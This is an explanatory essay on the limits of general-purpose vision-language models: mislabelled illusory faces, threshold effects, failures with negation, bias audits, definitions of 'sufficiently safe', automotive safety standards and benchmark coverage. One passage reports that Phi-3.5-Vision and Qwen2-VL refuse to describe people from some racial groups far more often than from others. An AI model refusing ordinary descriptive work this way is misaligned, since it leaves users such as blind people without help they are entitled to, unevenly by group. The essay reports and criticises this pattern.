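CLIP has to choose a label even when none fits, and adding "none of the above" may not help, as Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) found in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*. They used photographs of objects in which people see faces, such as electrical outlets and pieces of wood. Models had to classify each face as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. As a check, the researchers replaced the face with a plain patch of its average colour.

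A large CLIP model classified 87% of the plain patches as human when the text for "other" was "none of the above". CLIP treats that phrase as another label rather than an instruction, and presumably few captions in its training data resembled the phrase. The researchers then wrote four texts for each category and described "other" in concrete terms, such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". With these texts, the model classified none of the patches as human.

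A chat model can reply in its own words, but it may still report people who are not there. Qwen2-VL, a small open chat model, also called every plain patch human when the categories were described as kinds of face. When asked only to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person each time. LLaVA-1.5, another open chat model, called none of the patches human when given the same category descriptions. RetinaFace, a dedicated face detector, can report no face, and it reported one in only about 1% of the original object photographs.

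Models that mark a place in the picture can have the same problem. SteerViT, a research model, highlights the region that matches a phrase. It divides a fixed total of attention among small squares of the image, so some part always gets highlighted. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, gave it pictures of four people doing visible jobs. It could correctly highlight "the police officer", but not "the pizza", which was absent, or "the criminal", which nobody could identify by looking.

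The researchers tested whether SteerViT's highlighting looked different for requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. When they used the highlighting to tell which was which in random pairs with one of each, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A minimum confidence score can catch the missing pizza, but it is much less useful for "the criminal", because the picture contains people and nothing about them rules out a criminal record. Even SAM 3, which has a separate presence score, did not reject words like "criminal" without also rejecting jobs that were plainly visible. More training data may make a model more likely to judge people by appearance. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compares 43 CLIP models and reports that human-like impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality appeared only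 in those trained on the largest dataset.

Some chat models refuse to describe people from some groups more often than others. According to *VISTA* (2026), Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Refusing may be safer than guessing, but if an app for blind people used Phi-3.5-Vision or Qwen2-VL, its users would get descriptions of some groups less often than others.

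### Thresholds and the Members of Congress

Many systems return every label whose probability is above a threshold, instead of only the most probable one. Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold on photographs of Members of the United States Congress. CLIP identified every member's gender correctly. They then gave it 300 occupations as possible labels and compared thresholds of 0.5% and 4%.

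At a probability threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With 300 labels, the average probability is 0.33%, so a label needs only 1.5 times the average to reach the lower threshold, compared with 12 times for the higher one.

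A higher threshold did not remove every stereotype. The researchers also tested CLIP with the labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. At a threshold of 4%, CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. At 0.5%, "executive" also appeared for women, and the labels that distinguished men shifted to clothing, such as "suit" and "necktie". The same model could therefore look biased about jobs at one threshold and about appearance at the other.

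A threshold that works for one label set may be useless for another. With only the three labels in the invented example above, all three would pass a threshold of 4%, so the model would tag the boy as "child", "suspicious person" and "man". The right label has the highest probability, but a security guard searching for "suspicious person" would still find him.

Raising the threshold also makes the model miss more true matches, and the developer cannot choose one threshold that suits every use. A user searching for a missing child will probably prefer fifty wrong pictures to one missed sighting, while a shop that sends a guard after every match should prefer the reverse.

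### Synonyms and sentence templates

The wording around a label also affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that putting ImageNet labels into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences added another 3.5. Wording can also clarify a label that has two meanings. In one of their datasets "boxer" is a breed of dog, but CLIP might match the word to an athlete, so they added to the sentence that the photo showed a type of pet.

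Researchers who test models tend to choose labels carefully. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether models could tell city cars from country cars without relying on the background. They avoided the labels "urban" and "country", which could match the street or field behind the car. Instead they used "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for city cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. An ordinary user with the same task might well type "urban" and "country" and end up classifying the backgrounds instead of the cars.

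Chen and colleagues measured how much a description alone can change a model's answer. The table gives the share of 400 illusory faces that each model called human, although people had seen them as animals, cartoons or other non-human things.

| How the prompt described the five categories | LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, large version |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 11% | 59% |
| As kinds of face | 59% | 44% |
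| With "face-like pattern" added | 96% | 17% |

The pictures were identical in each row, but the fuller descriptions shifted the two models' answers in opposite directions. At 96%, LLaVA-1.5 was no longer responding specifically to the faces, because it also called every plain colour patch human. These are deliberately ambiguous pictures and older models, so wording probably matters less for a clear photograph of a bus, but it may still matter for an ambiguous image such as a blurred figure at the edge of a camera's view.

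Chat models' answers also depend on how a user words the question. *Promptception* (2025) tested eight open and two commercial models on multiple-choice questions about images and video, and found that performance varied with the phrasing of the instructions. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) adds that answers shift with the order and labels of the options. It recommends rephrasing the question and shuffling the options to average out these effects.

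A deployer could also ask the model about each case in several wordings and pass the case to a person if the answers disagree. This would multiply the running cost, and it would miss any error that the model repeats under every wording. Both works predate the strongest chat models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about how much those models still depend on phrasing.

### Asking for what is absent

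Negation is a particular problem for CLIP. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, showed it photographs with four sentences each, only one of which was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one dataset of everyday photographs, CLIP chose the correct sentence 82% of the time when that sentence named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said that something was absent.

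A score so far below chance means the model is making a consistent mistake. Given a photograph of a dog and the sentences "This image does not include a cat" and "This image does not include a dog", CLIP tends to choose the second, which is false, because it largely ignores the "not" and only that sentence mentions something in the picture. The researchers found that the embeddings of "a dog" and "no dog" were almost indistinguishable.

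If the site manager searches for "person without a helmet", the results could therefore include people wearing helmets. Searching for "bareheaded person" avoids the negation and might work better, but he would have to test it.

The effect on ordinary image searches was smaller. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a statement that something was absent to an ordinary description, three standard CLIP models were about 7 or 8 percentage points less likely to include the right picture in their top five results. But the models could still use the rest of the description to find the picture. When pairs of pictures differed mainly in whether one object was present, a version of CLIP trained to handle sentence structure did 23 points worse.

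Larger and newer encoders did no better on the multiple-choice test. A likely reason is that people rarely mention in captions what a picture lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on millions of artificial captions with negations and report a 28% gain in accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. *Not Just What's There* warns that such training can damage what the model already does well, and proposes adding a separate component for negation instead.

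Despite this work, *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models and found that chat models also have trouble with negation. Performance fell and then rose as model size increased, so the largest current models may do better than those tested.

### Later audits and what has improved

Several teams have since repeated versions of the 2021 experiment. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models from OpenCLIP, a public family of models built like CLIP, on 597 photographs of people with neutral expressions in identical grey T-shirts. They kept the seven offensive labels from 2021 but included only one harmless label, "human being".

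The models almost never chose a non-human label, but many chose "criminal". For the larger models, increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs raised the share of Black men labelled "criminal" from 12% to 77%. For one of the smaller designs, the same increase lowered it from 99% to 80%. These rates are far higher than in 2021, probably in part because the models had one harmless label and seven offensive ones to choose from.

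Birhane and colleagues accept that a synonym for "human being" or a different sentence template could reverse their results. But they point out that they followed the standard published instructions, used very simple photographs, and still found it hard to avoid harmful answers. This is a fair defence, because an ordinary user would probably follow the same instructions.

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) used FairFace again to test both CLIP and OpenCLIP. The models gave crime-related labels to between 3% and 13% of the photographs and non-human labels to no more than 1%. The drop in non-human labels from 4.9% in 2021 does not show that newer models are better, because the labels and scoring had changed. OpenAI's large CLIP, the size of model that Agarwal and colleagues had audited, also gave non-human labels to 0% of the photographs in the new test. It gave crime-related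 labels to 13%, in line with the 2021 results.

In the newest audit, Azizi and colleagues found that models differ in how much crime words change how often they select a Black person. They showed SteerViT pictures of people who were identical except for race. It selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often when given crime words than when given occupations. In real photographs, the difference was 2.6 points. In SAM 3, Grounding DINO and two other models, the difference was no more than about one point. The words "criminal" and "thief" never appeared in the captions used to train SteerViT to follow phrases, so a developer could not have prevented its result by deleting them.

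Three of those four models, including SAM 3, showed stronger gender stereotypes about occupations than SteerViT did. So a model can do well on the best-known test and badly on another. Ordinary accuracy tests can also miss bias. When the researchers showed SteerViT four women of different races and asked for "the man", it chose the Black woman 75.6% of the time. Yet it recognised gender in individual pictures with 94% to 99% accuracy for every race.

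Larger models are not reliably fairer. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models on their car pictures, which might show a pickup in a city street beside a traffic light. They scored each model on its worst combination of car, background and nearby object. Two models with ImageNet scores of about 83% scored 86% and 31% on this measure. The second did worse than guessing, since there were only two possible answers. Across all 194 models, the number of parameters was almost unrelated to the score.

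Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the filtering, although the models in the two groups may also have differed in design. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes Google's successor to an earlier CLIP-like model. After Google trained it on data adjusted to reduce bias, one version's score for associating objects with a particular gender fell from 35.5 to 7.3. But the gap in its accuracy between household objects from richer and poorer homes narrowed only from 32.0 to 31.1 percentage points.

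### How far better prompts can solve the problem

Many of these errors come from badly written prompts, and better instructions for users could reduce them. One extra label removed most of the offensive answers for images of young children, and a concrete description of "other" stopped CLIP from detecting people in blank patches. Neither fix required retraining. A developer could tell users to include a label for everyone who might appear, to avoid "not" and to leave out judgements that no photograph can support.

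But the user still has to know which label is missing. Agarwal and colleagues noticed the problem with children because every FairFace photograph came with an age. A shopkeeper with unlabelled footage would see only a list of people flagged as suspicious, and might never check it for children. The biologist cannot leave out "gorilla", because she needs labels for the animals she is studying.

A change that reduces one model's errors can increase another's. Describing the categories as kinds of face made CLIP call fewer objects human but made LLaVA-1.5 call many more objects human. Al Sahili and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the label embeddings to remove associations with gender and race. On the smaller CLIP, the method nearly eliminated the gap between men and women in crime-related labels, but it raised the share of all photographs given such a label from 8% to 28%. On the larger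 CLIP, it increased both the gap and the share.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested two rewordings of the instructions on three tasks where chat models performed unequally across groups. The inequalities stayed about the same, with a few large exceptions. One rewording also caused Llama 3.2 to give many answers outside the required categories.

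Guidance does not stop users who want the harmful output. A shopkeeper who types "suspicious person" is using the tool as he intends, and a better prompt would only give him more convincing results. The developer could instead train the model to refuse, as Azizi and colleagues did with SafeSteer, a modified SteerViT that can decline to point at anything. It refused 99.8% of the sensitive words used in its training and, on their benchmark, never refused a request for a visible person or job.

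SafeSteer refused only 62% of sensitive words that were not in its training data. It gave nearly all of these words a higher refusal score than the legitimate requests, but the score was often below the threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, though to choose one, a developer needs examples of what users will type.

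## What counts as sufficiently safe when the task is not fixed

A developer who sets a threshold for refusals also has to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable. Agarwal and colleagues faced this problem when they tested a model on Members of Congress, and occupations such as "mobster" appeared only at the lower threshold. They asked what "sufficiently safe behaviour" would mean for a model with such a wide and unpredictable range of uses. They left the question open, but rejected the idea that the model with the higher score on an accuracy test is the "better" one.

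*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers on AI systems in general. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, but only 25% assessed how people interact with that output. Many had no guidance on what score should make someone change the design or cancel the deployment.

### One miss rate in three uses

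ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a general-purpose vision model, both depend on the use. A simple formula for expected harm makes this clear:

H(u) = Σ_e P(e|u) · C(e,u)

Here u is the use and e is a kind of error, such as a missed crack or a false alarm. P(e|u) is the probability that a picture in that use leads to that error, and C(e,u) is the average harm that follows. Summing P(e|u)C(e,u) over all kinds of error gives H(u), the expected harm per picture.

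Suppose a model misses 2% of the pictures that show what the user is looking for, and three users each give it 10,000 pictures. The figures in this table are invented.

| Use | Pictures that show the target | Expected misses | Average cost of a miss | Expected harm from misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a dog in a photo album | 500 | 10 | $0.10 | $1 |
| Finding dangerous cracks in rails | 20 | 0.4 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
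| Finding urgent cases among medical scans | 200 | 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The album search has the most misses and does almost no harm. The rail figure is based on one missed crack in 100 causing a derailment that costs $20 million. If an inspector walks the line the same evening and finds nine in ten of the cracks the model missed, the expected harm falls to $8,000. In the hospital, a missed patient waits in the ordinary queue, so the harm depends on whether that queue takes an hour or two days. A developer who knew only the 2% miss rate could not work out the harm in any of these cases.

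False alarms also add to the sum. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the remaining pictures, the owner of the album scrolls past 95 photographs without dogs. The railway sends inspectors to about 100 sound rails, which costs $20,000 at $200 a visit. The hospital moves 98 non-urgent patients to the front of the queue, so some urgent patients wait longer.

Assuming the same 2% everywhere is also generous, because the miss rate changes with the task, the camera, the label set and the wording.

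The formula has its own weaknesses. Someone has to assign a number to the harm of a death or an insult. The total is the same whether errors affect everyone equally or only one group. The formula also counts only errors, so giving a stalker the right address would add nothing to the total unless e also includes correct answers that hurt someone.

To calculate the model's total expected harm, a developer would have to multiply H(u) by the number of pictures in each use and add up the results. After people have downloaded the model, the developer does not know all of its uses or how many pictures each one involves.

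### Five definitions of "sufficiently safe"

Without a single figure for the model, people have to define "sufficiently safe" in another way. There are at least five candidates.

A model could count as safe if it is safe for each named use. This matches the normal practice of safety engineers, who write a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence. According to the glossary of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, a safety case covers "a specific application in a specific operating environment". The definition works well for a railway with one kind of camera and a fixed prompt, because its engineers can count the cracks, estimate the costs and decide. But people choose general-purpose models partly because they don't have to name their uses in advance. Tests of ten named uses may give little evidence about an eleventh, and a ban on all other uses would stop a blind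 person from asking about an unfamiliar washing machine. A named use can also be too broad, since "person detection" could mean counting shoppers or stopping a saw before it reaches someone's hand.

A developer could instead describe a class of uses and keep the harm, H(u), below some figure for every use in it. One class might be "searches of your own photographs, with results that only you see", which covers searches for dogs, snowploughs and anything else without anyone having to list them. Most of the safety comes from the setting, where errors do little harm. Wider classes can include much more harmful uses. "Finding people in video", for example, includes both looking for a lost toddler and following an ex-partner, so its worst case is terrible however accurate the model is. Testers can find bad cases within a class, but they can't easily show that there are no worse ones.

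Another possibility is a minimum that holds in every use, such as reliable confidence scores or a refusal to identify people. The developer can build it in once, and it protects people even when the user tests nothing. But some of these minimums depend on the use. Suppose a crack detector flags 90% of cracked rails and 10% of intact ones. On a test set in which half the rails are cracked, 90% of its warnings are correct, so a stated confidence of 90% looks reliable. On a line where one rail in 1,000 is cracked, fewer than 1% of its warnings are correct. A refusal to identify people transfers more easily between uses, although it would also keep the model from helping a family name the relatives in an old photograph. It does not prevent missed cracks, and a user who has downloaded the model may be able to remove it.

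People could also ask whether the system is at least as safe as what it replaces. In ISO's examples for cars, a manufacturer can take an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics, or compare the sideways push from an unwanted steering correction with a gust of wind that drivers can handle. This avoids demanding perfection from a machine when the people doing the job make mistakes too. If inspectors miss 5% of cracks, a model that misses 2% looks like an improvement, but less so if the inspectors miss hairline cracks and the model misses wide ones filled with snow.

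However, many new uses, such as checking everyone who walks past a camera, do not replace an existing practice. A tool that makes many more decisions can also do more harm in total, even if each decision is more accurate. A guard who stops 50 people a day and is wrong about 4% of them stops two innocent people, whereas the camera in the earlier example was wrong about only 1% of passers-by but raised about 200 false alerts.

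The last candidate is to judge the model by how it was developed. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets requirements for the development process as well as the product. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 software methods that the standard requires, and explains that riskier functions require more rigour. A developer can follow a process before anyone knows the final use, and the process can include collecting error reports and correcting errors after release. But a developer could complete every step and still release a model that misses cracks. Evidence about the process is most convincing when products made the same way have a long record of safe use, and a newly trained general-purpose model has no such record for a task that nobody has tried. Developers also need a specific use to examine when they follow a process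 for finding hazards.

These definitions would probably work best together. A developer can meet a minimum and follow a sound process before release, but neither shows how many cracks a railway will miss when it uses the model. To estimate that, the railway can measure the model on its own line and compare it with its inspectors. For low-stakes searches, a well-chosen class of uses may be enough.

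### A proof about fair representations

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful encoder can guarantee that every classifier built on its output will treat groups fairly, whatever the task. Some researchers had hoped to achieve this much stronger minimum by transforming people's data once. For a vision model, the guarantee would have to cover every system that uses its embeddings.

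They define a representation as a function F that turns a person's data x into F(x), and assume that the classifier receives only F(x). An image encoder fits this description. Their main measure of fairness is equalised odds, which requires a classifier to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in two groups, A and D:

Unfairness = ½|FNR_A − FNR_D| + ½|FPR_A − FPR_D|

FNR is the share of positive cases that the classifier misses, and FPR is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. The result runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect classifier scores 0.

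The theorem concerns two different yes-or-no tasks on the same population. In at least one of them, the true answer must be "yes" more often for one group than for the other. Under these assumptions, no representation can both contain enough information to do the two tasks perfectly and guarantee that *every* classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds for both. (Exact opposites, such as "helmet" and "no helmet", are an exception, because they are really the same task.)

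Suppose a building site has ten employees and ten contractors, and the manager wants to know who is wearing a helmet and who is wearing a reflective vest.

| Group | Helmet and vest | Helmet only | Vest only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Contractors | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Eight of ten employees and four of ten contractors wear helmets, and five people in each group wear vests. An encoder that supports checks for both helmets and vests has to preserve the information about helmets, so someone can build a classifier that answers "vest" whenever a person has a helmet. This classifier misses three of the five contractors who are wearing vests and none of the five employees who are. It wrongly reports vests on three of the five employees without them and two of the five contractors without them. Averaging the differences between the groups in these two error rates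 gives an unfairness of ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4. The developer could prevent this by removing the information about helmets, but then nobody could use the encoder to check for helmets.

If a representation supports a perfect classifier for each of two tasks, a user can always apply either classifier to the other task. Lechner and colleagues show that each classifier can satisfy equalised odds on the other's task only if the two groups have equal rates of "yes" in both tasks.

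How much this matters depends on the user. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds: malicious users who want to discriminate, users who want accurate answers, and users who actively try to be fair. The theorem rules out protection against malicious users. An honest site manager would use the perfect vest classifier, which is fair by this measure. But a developer who lets anyone download an encoder cannot choose its users, and real classifiers are not perfect.

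A change in the population can also make a classifier unfair. Demographic parity requires the same share of "yes" answers in each group. Any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer will break this rule on a population where everyone from one group gets a "yes" and everyone from the other gets a "no". By a similar argument, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and doesn't always give the same answer, has an unfairness of at least 0.5 on some population when measured by equalised odds.

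Those populations are extreme, but ordinary ones differ too. Lechner and colleagues imagine a designer who has data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch that later receives 80 loan applications from the first group and 37 from the second. A classifier that gives loans to equal shares of both groups in the designer's data may not do so at the branch.

A developer also cannot approve the parts of an embedding one at a time. One number might be the result of a coin toss for each person, and another might be the same result for employees and the opposite for contractors. Each number is random on its own, but together they reveal who is a contractor, so a classifier can treat the two groups completely differently. Lechner and colleagues prove that additional information never reduces the options of either a malicious user or one who wants to be fair. A general-purpose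 encoder is therefore useful to both, because it retains a lot of information in order to serve many tasks.

The theorem rules out one kind of minimum standard, a guarantee of group fairness for all tasks and all users. A developer can still make a narrower promise about a known task and population. A designer who knows the population can achieve demographic parity for it, and with labelled examples from the task can also work on equalised odds. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees for unknown tasks, and exact guarantees on seven measures of fairness when those measures do not conflict. The theorem does not address missed cracks or insulting labels as such.

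### How car makers use parts designed for no particular car

The car industry has long dealt with a similar problem. A chip company may design a microcontroller, a small computer on a chip, before it knows whether a customer will use it for brakes or windscreen wipers. ISO 26262 covers risks from malfunctions in vehicle electronics and aims for the absence of "unreasonable risk", which ISO defines as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The chip company doesn't know the context or the function's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, the rating that determines how strict the development has to be.

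The company can still develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* gives guidance on this approach, with examples for whole systems, hardware and software. The company assumes a plausible use, such as controlling the brakes. It might also assume temperatures from −40 to 125 °C and a separate circuit that restarts the chip within 10 milliseconds if it stops responding. It works out safety requirements from these assumptions, then designs and tests the chip against them.

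The company gives its customers the assumptions along with the chip. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a guide from a testing company, says such a part should come with documents that include an analysis of possible failures and a safety manual explaining how to install, configure and test it. The car maker then has to check the assumptions against the real car, because the chip's safety depends on them being met. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a chip manufacturer, makes the integrator, the company that builds the part into a system, responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of them. If the restart circuit in the car needs 50 milliseconds, the car maker must improve it, choose another chip or show that the delay is safe.

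A part can also cause an accident when nothing has broken. An emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a car and brake hard on a motorway, even though its camera and computer are working as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards. The cause may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or a technical limit, such as a camera that can't see far enough. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for the circumstances in which such a weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver turning on a motorway function in a town.

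ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that under ISO 21448, the manufacturer has to show that the function is safe in known situations and that drivers are sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. This fits vision models better than the older standard's concern with faults, because the software is running normally when CLIP labels a child "suspicious person". But a car maker knows that its cars will drive on roads, so it can estimate how often they will meet snow or strange signs. The developer of a general-purpose vision model doesn't know even that much about how the model will be used.

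ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of an AI component, from the data used to train it to monitoring on the road. It does not set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, on the grounds that the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Instead, each project has to make its own argument, with evidence, that its AI component is safe. The engineers of the whole vehicle remain responsible for analysing hazards. So even in an industry with a fairly narrow range of uses, the newest standard does not offer a test for whether a model is safe in general. It also covers machine learning broadly, without going into detail on deep neural networks, the type of model behind CLIP and SAM 3.

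Engineers can misjudge the role of a part even when they know the vehicle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to show that weak AI perception can cause dangerous behaviour in components rated "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is considered enough. It recommends applying the standards for faults, intended functions and AI together. The details of these standards may change, since ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

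### Could a vision model come with a safety manual?

Trained models fit badly into this system. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that the standard's development process assumes engineers can fully specify what a component should do, but a model learns from examples that are always incomplete. General-purpose vision models fit even worse, because the user supplies part of the specification by typing a phrase.

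Suppose a developer tries anyway. The entries below are invented, but they are of the kind that a safety manual might contain.

| Part of the manual | Microcontroller | General-purpose vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | −40 to 125 °C | Sharp photographs taken in daylight |
| Permitted input | 3.0 to 3.6 volts | A short noun phrase and an image at least 1,000 pixels wide |
| What the integrator must add | A circuit that restarts the chip within 10 milliseconds | A person who checks every result with a score below 0.7 |
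| What the developer then promises | Fewer than 10 dangerous failures in a billion hours | Fewer than 2% of targets missed, whatever the phrase |

The developer could write most of the first three rows. Software can reject a small image or a long sentence, and the developer could replace "sharp" and "daylight" with measurable limits on blur and brightness. Stating how closely the pictures must resemble the training data, which the deployer has often never seen, is much harder. Asking a person to check doubtful results helps only if the model's mistakes tend to have low scores. Axis already publishes something similar for its camera search when it warns that searches for stationary objects mostly fail.

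The promise in the last row is the main problem. A microcontroller performs a fixed set of operations, and its maker can test them all under the stated conditions. The developer of the vision model would have to vouch for its performance on every phrase a user might type. A test showing that the model finds 98% of yellow school buses is no evidence that it will find 98% of hairline cracks.

The developer could make the promise credible by narrowing it to a fixed phrase, camera, distance to the rail and threshold. It could then measure the miss rate on several thousand rails and publish the result, and a railway could check whether its own cameras and rails match those assumptions. That would be a reasonable safety element out of context, but only because the developer had foreseen the task. It would not help with a task the developer had not foreseen, such as a biologist's search for one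 species in one valley.

A manual with the last row left blank would still be useful to everyone else. It would list the conditions deployers should check and state clearly that they need to test for themselves any phrase the developer has not tried. Today many deployers have to discover these conditions by accident.

Somebody also has to read the manual. A car maker employs engineers to check the assumptions in a chip's manual, but a receptionist who searches camera footage is acting as an integrator and has probably never heard the term. The company that sells the search tool could do much of this work, for instance by limiting searches to those it has tested, though customers would then have less freedom in what they search for.

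Some harmful uses would pass every check. A stalker, for example, could supply sharp photographs taken in daylight, type a short noun phrase and carefully check the doubtful results. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, and a safety manual does not protect against them.

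## Why benchmark suites do not cover future uses

A developer who cannot guarantee how a model will handle every phrase a user might type can still test it on many tasks and publish the scores. A benchmark suite is a collection of such tests. Its tasks are a sample of all possible tasks, and standard statistical methods can estimate the model's performance on the rest, provided the sample was drawn at random.

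### What a perfect record would show

Suppose people will use a model for a great many tasks, and it fails at a share q of them. A tester decides what counts as failing, such as missing more than 2% of the targets, and draws n tasks at random. Each has a probability of 1 − q of going well, so the probability that all n go well is (1 − q)^n. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every value of q that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives:

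q_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tasks tested without a failure | Share of all tasks that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP lists 33 test datasets. Even if these were a random sample of the tasks CLIP might be used for, and CLIP had passed on all of them, its failure rate across those tasks could still be as high as 8.7%, at 95% confidence. A single failure among the 33 would raise that limit to 13.6%. CLIP did badly at several tasks, including counting.

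### Why the bound does not apply as it stands

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Six of CLIP's 33 datasets have ImageNet in their names, and a model that recognises ImageNet's objects in one of them will probably recognise many in the others. Counting the six as one leaves 28 tasks and raises the limit to 10.1%.

A bigger problem is that the datasets cover subjects for which researchers had already collected labelled pictures, such as food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets and handwritten digits. They are not a random sample of CLIP's future uses, and none is dedicated to cracked rails, for example.

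Suppose the 33 datasets were a fair sample of 80% of future uses, and the other 20% were of kinds that no dataset resembles. Passing all 33 would put the upper limit on failures at 8.7% in the first group but give no information about the second, where every use might fail. The upper limit for all uses would be 0.8 × 8.7% + 20%, or about 27%. Thousands more datasets of the familiar kinds could not bring that limit below 20%. The 80% is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the real figure for uses that don't exist yet.

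Two suites drawn from Roboflow Universe, a website that hosts more than 500,000 user-uploaded public datasets, show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. The older suite, ODinW-13, mostly covers objects that are common online. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer suite of 100 datasets that deliberately excludes those with common classes. The detector Grounding DINO scored 49.2 out of 100 on the older suite and 15.7 on the newer one. For SAM 3, Carion and colleagues report 61.0 and 15.2. A railway with a new task could not tell from these figures which suite's score would better predict performance on that task.

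Scores also depend on the testing procedure. Some published ODinW-13 scores come from tests that gave the model only the names of objects present in each picture. This prevents many false detections, but a user searching for something usually doesn't know whether it is there. When Robicheaux and colleagues gave the models the full list of names, the score of the chat model Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.9 to 33.7, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 43.1 to 30.9.

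An average over many tasks can also hide the worst result. Grounding DINO's average of 15.7 includes 28.2 on plants and animals and 2.1 on medical images. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kiri Wagstaff, who objected to such averages in 2012. She pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for telling iris species apart, but that someone checking whether a mushroom is safe to eat might want 99% or more.

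*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) recommends considering the spread of results as well as the average, and notes that failures may be random or follow a pattern. A pocket calculator fails on numbers too long for its display, which is easy to anticipate. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would be much less useful. A vision model's failures are easier to work around if they are like the pocket calculator's, for example if the model fails only on objects below a certain size.

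### What current suites contain

Benchmark suites have grown much larger since CLIP. The table describes three recent ones. For VMDT, it counts only the tests of models that answer questions about videos.

| Suite | Contents | Source of the tasks | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Co | 207,000 phrases, with 121,000 images and videos | Phrases that AI models proposed, and existing datasets | Long descriptions and questions that require reasoning |
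| Roboflow100-VL | 100 datasets with 564 classes and 164,149 images | Popular uploads, minus common classes | Tasks whose owners never published their pictures |
| VMDT | 8,939 test items on five topics | Company policies, earlier benchmarks and existing videos | Privacy risks other than working out a location |

Meta built the SA-Co benchmark for SAM 3. The first part covers seven kinds of image, with annotations from three people for each phrase. The second covers ten kinds, with annotations from one person. The rest consists of nine existing datasets and three kinds of video. SAM 3 scored 54.1 on the first part, 49.6 on the second, and 42.6 on a part that reuses existing datasets.

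A perfect record on the 207,000 phrases would not rule out failure on pictures from a railway's camera, which may be unlike any in the suite. If the phrases were independent, randomly chosen tasks, that record would limit the failure rate to about 0.0014%. Counting each kind of image or video and each existing dataset as one test gives at most 29 tests and a limit of 9.8%. The right count probably lies somewhere in between, since the phrases also differ from one another.

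The phrases are also clearer than what people type. When Meta collected the data, an AI model first suggested phrases for a picture, and human annotators could then reject any that were ambiguous or that they could not match to something visible. The data may therefore leave out phrases like "suspicious person", which a shopkeeper could still type.

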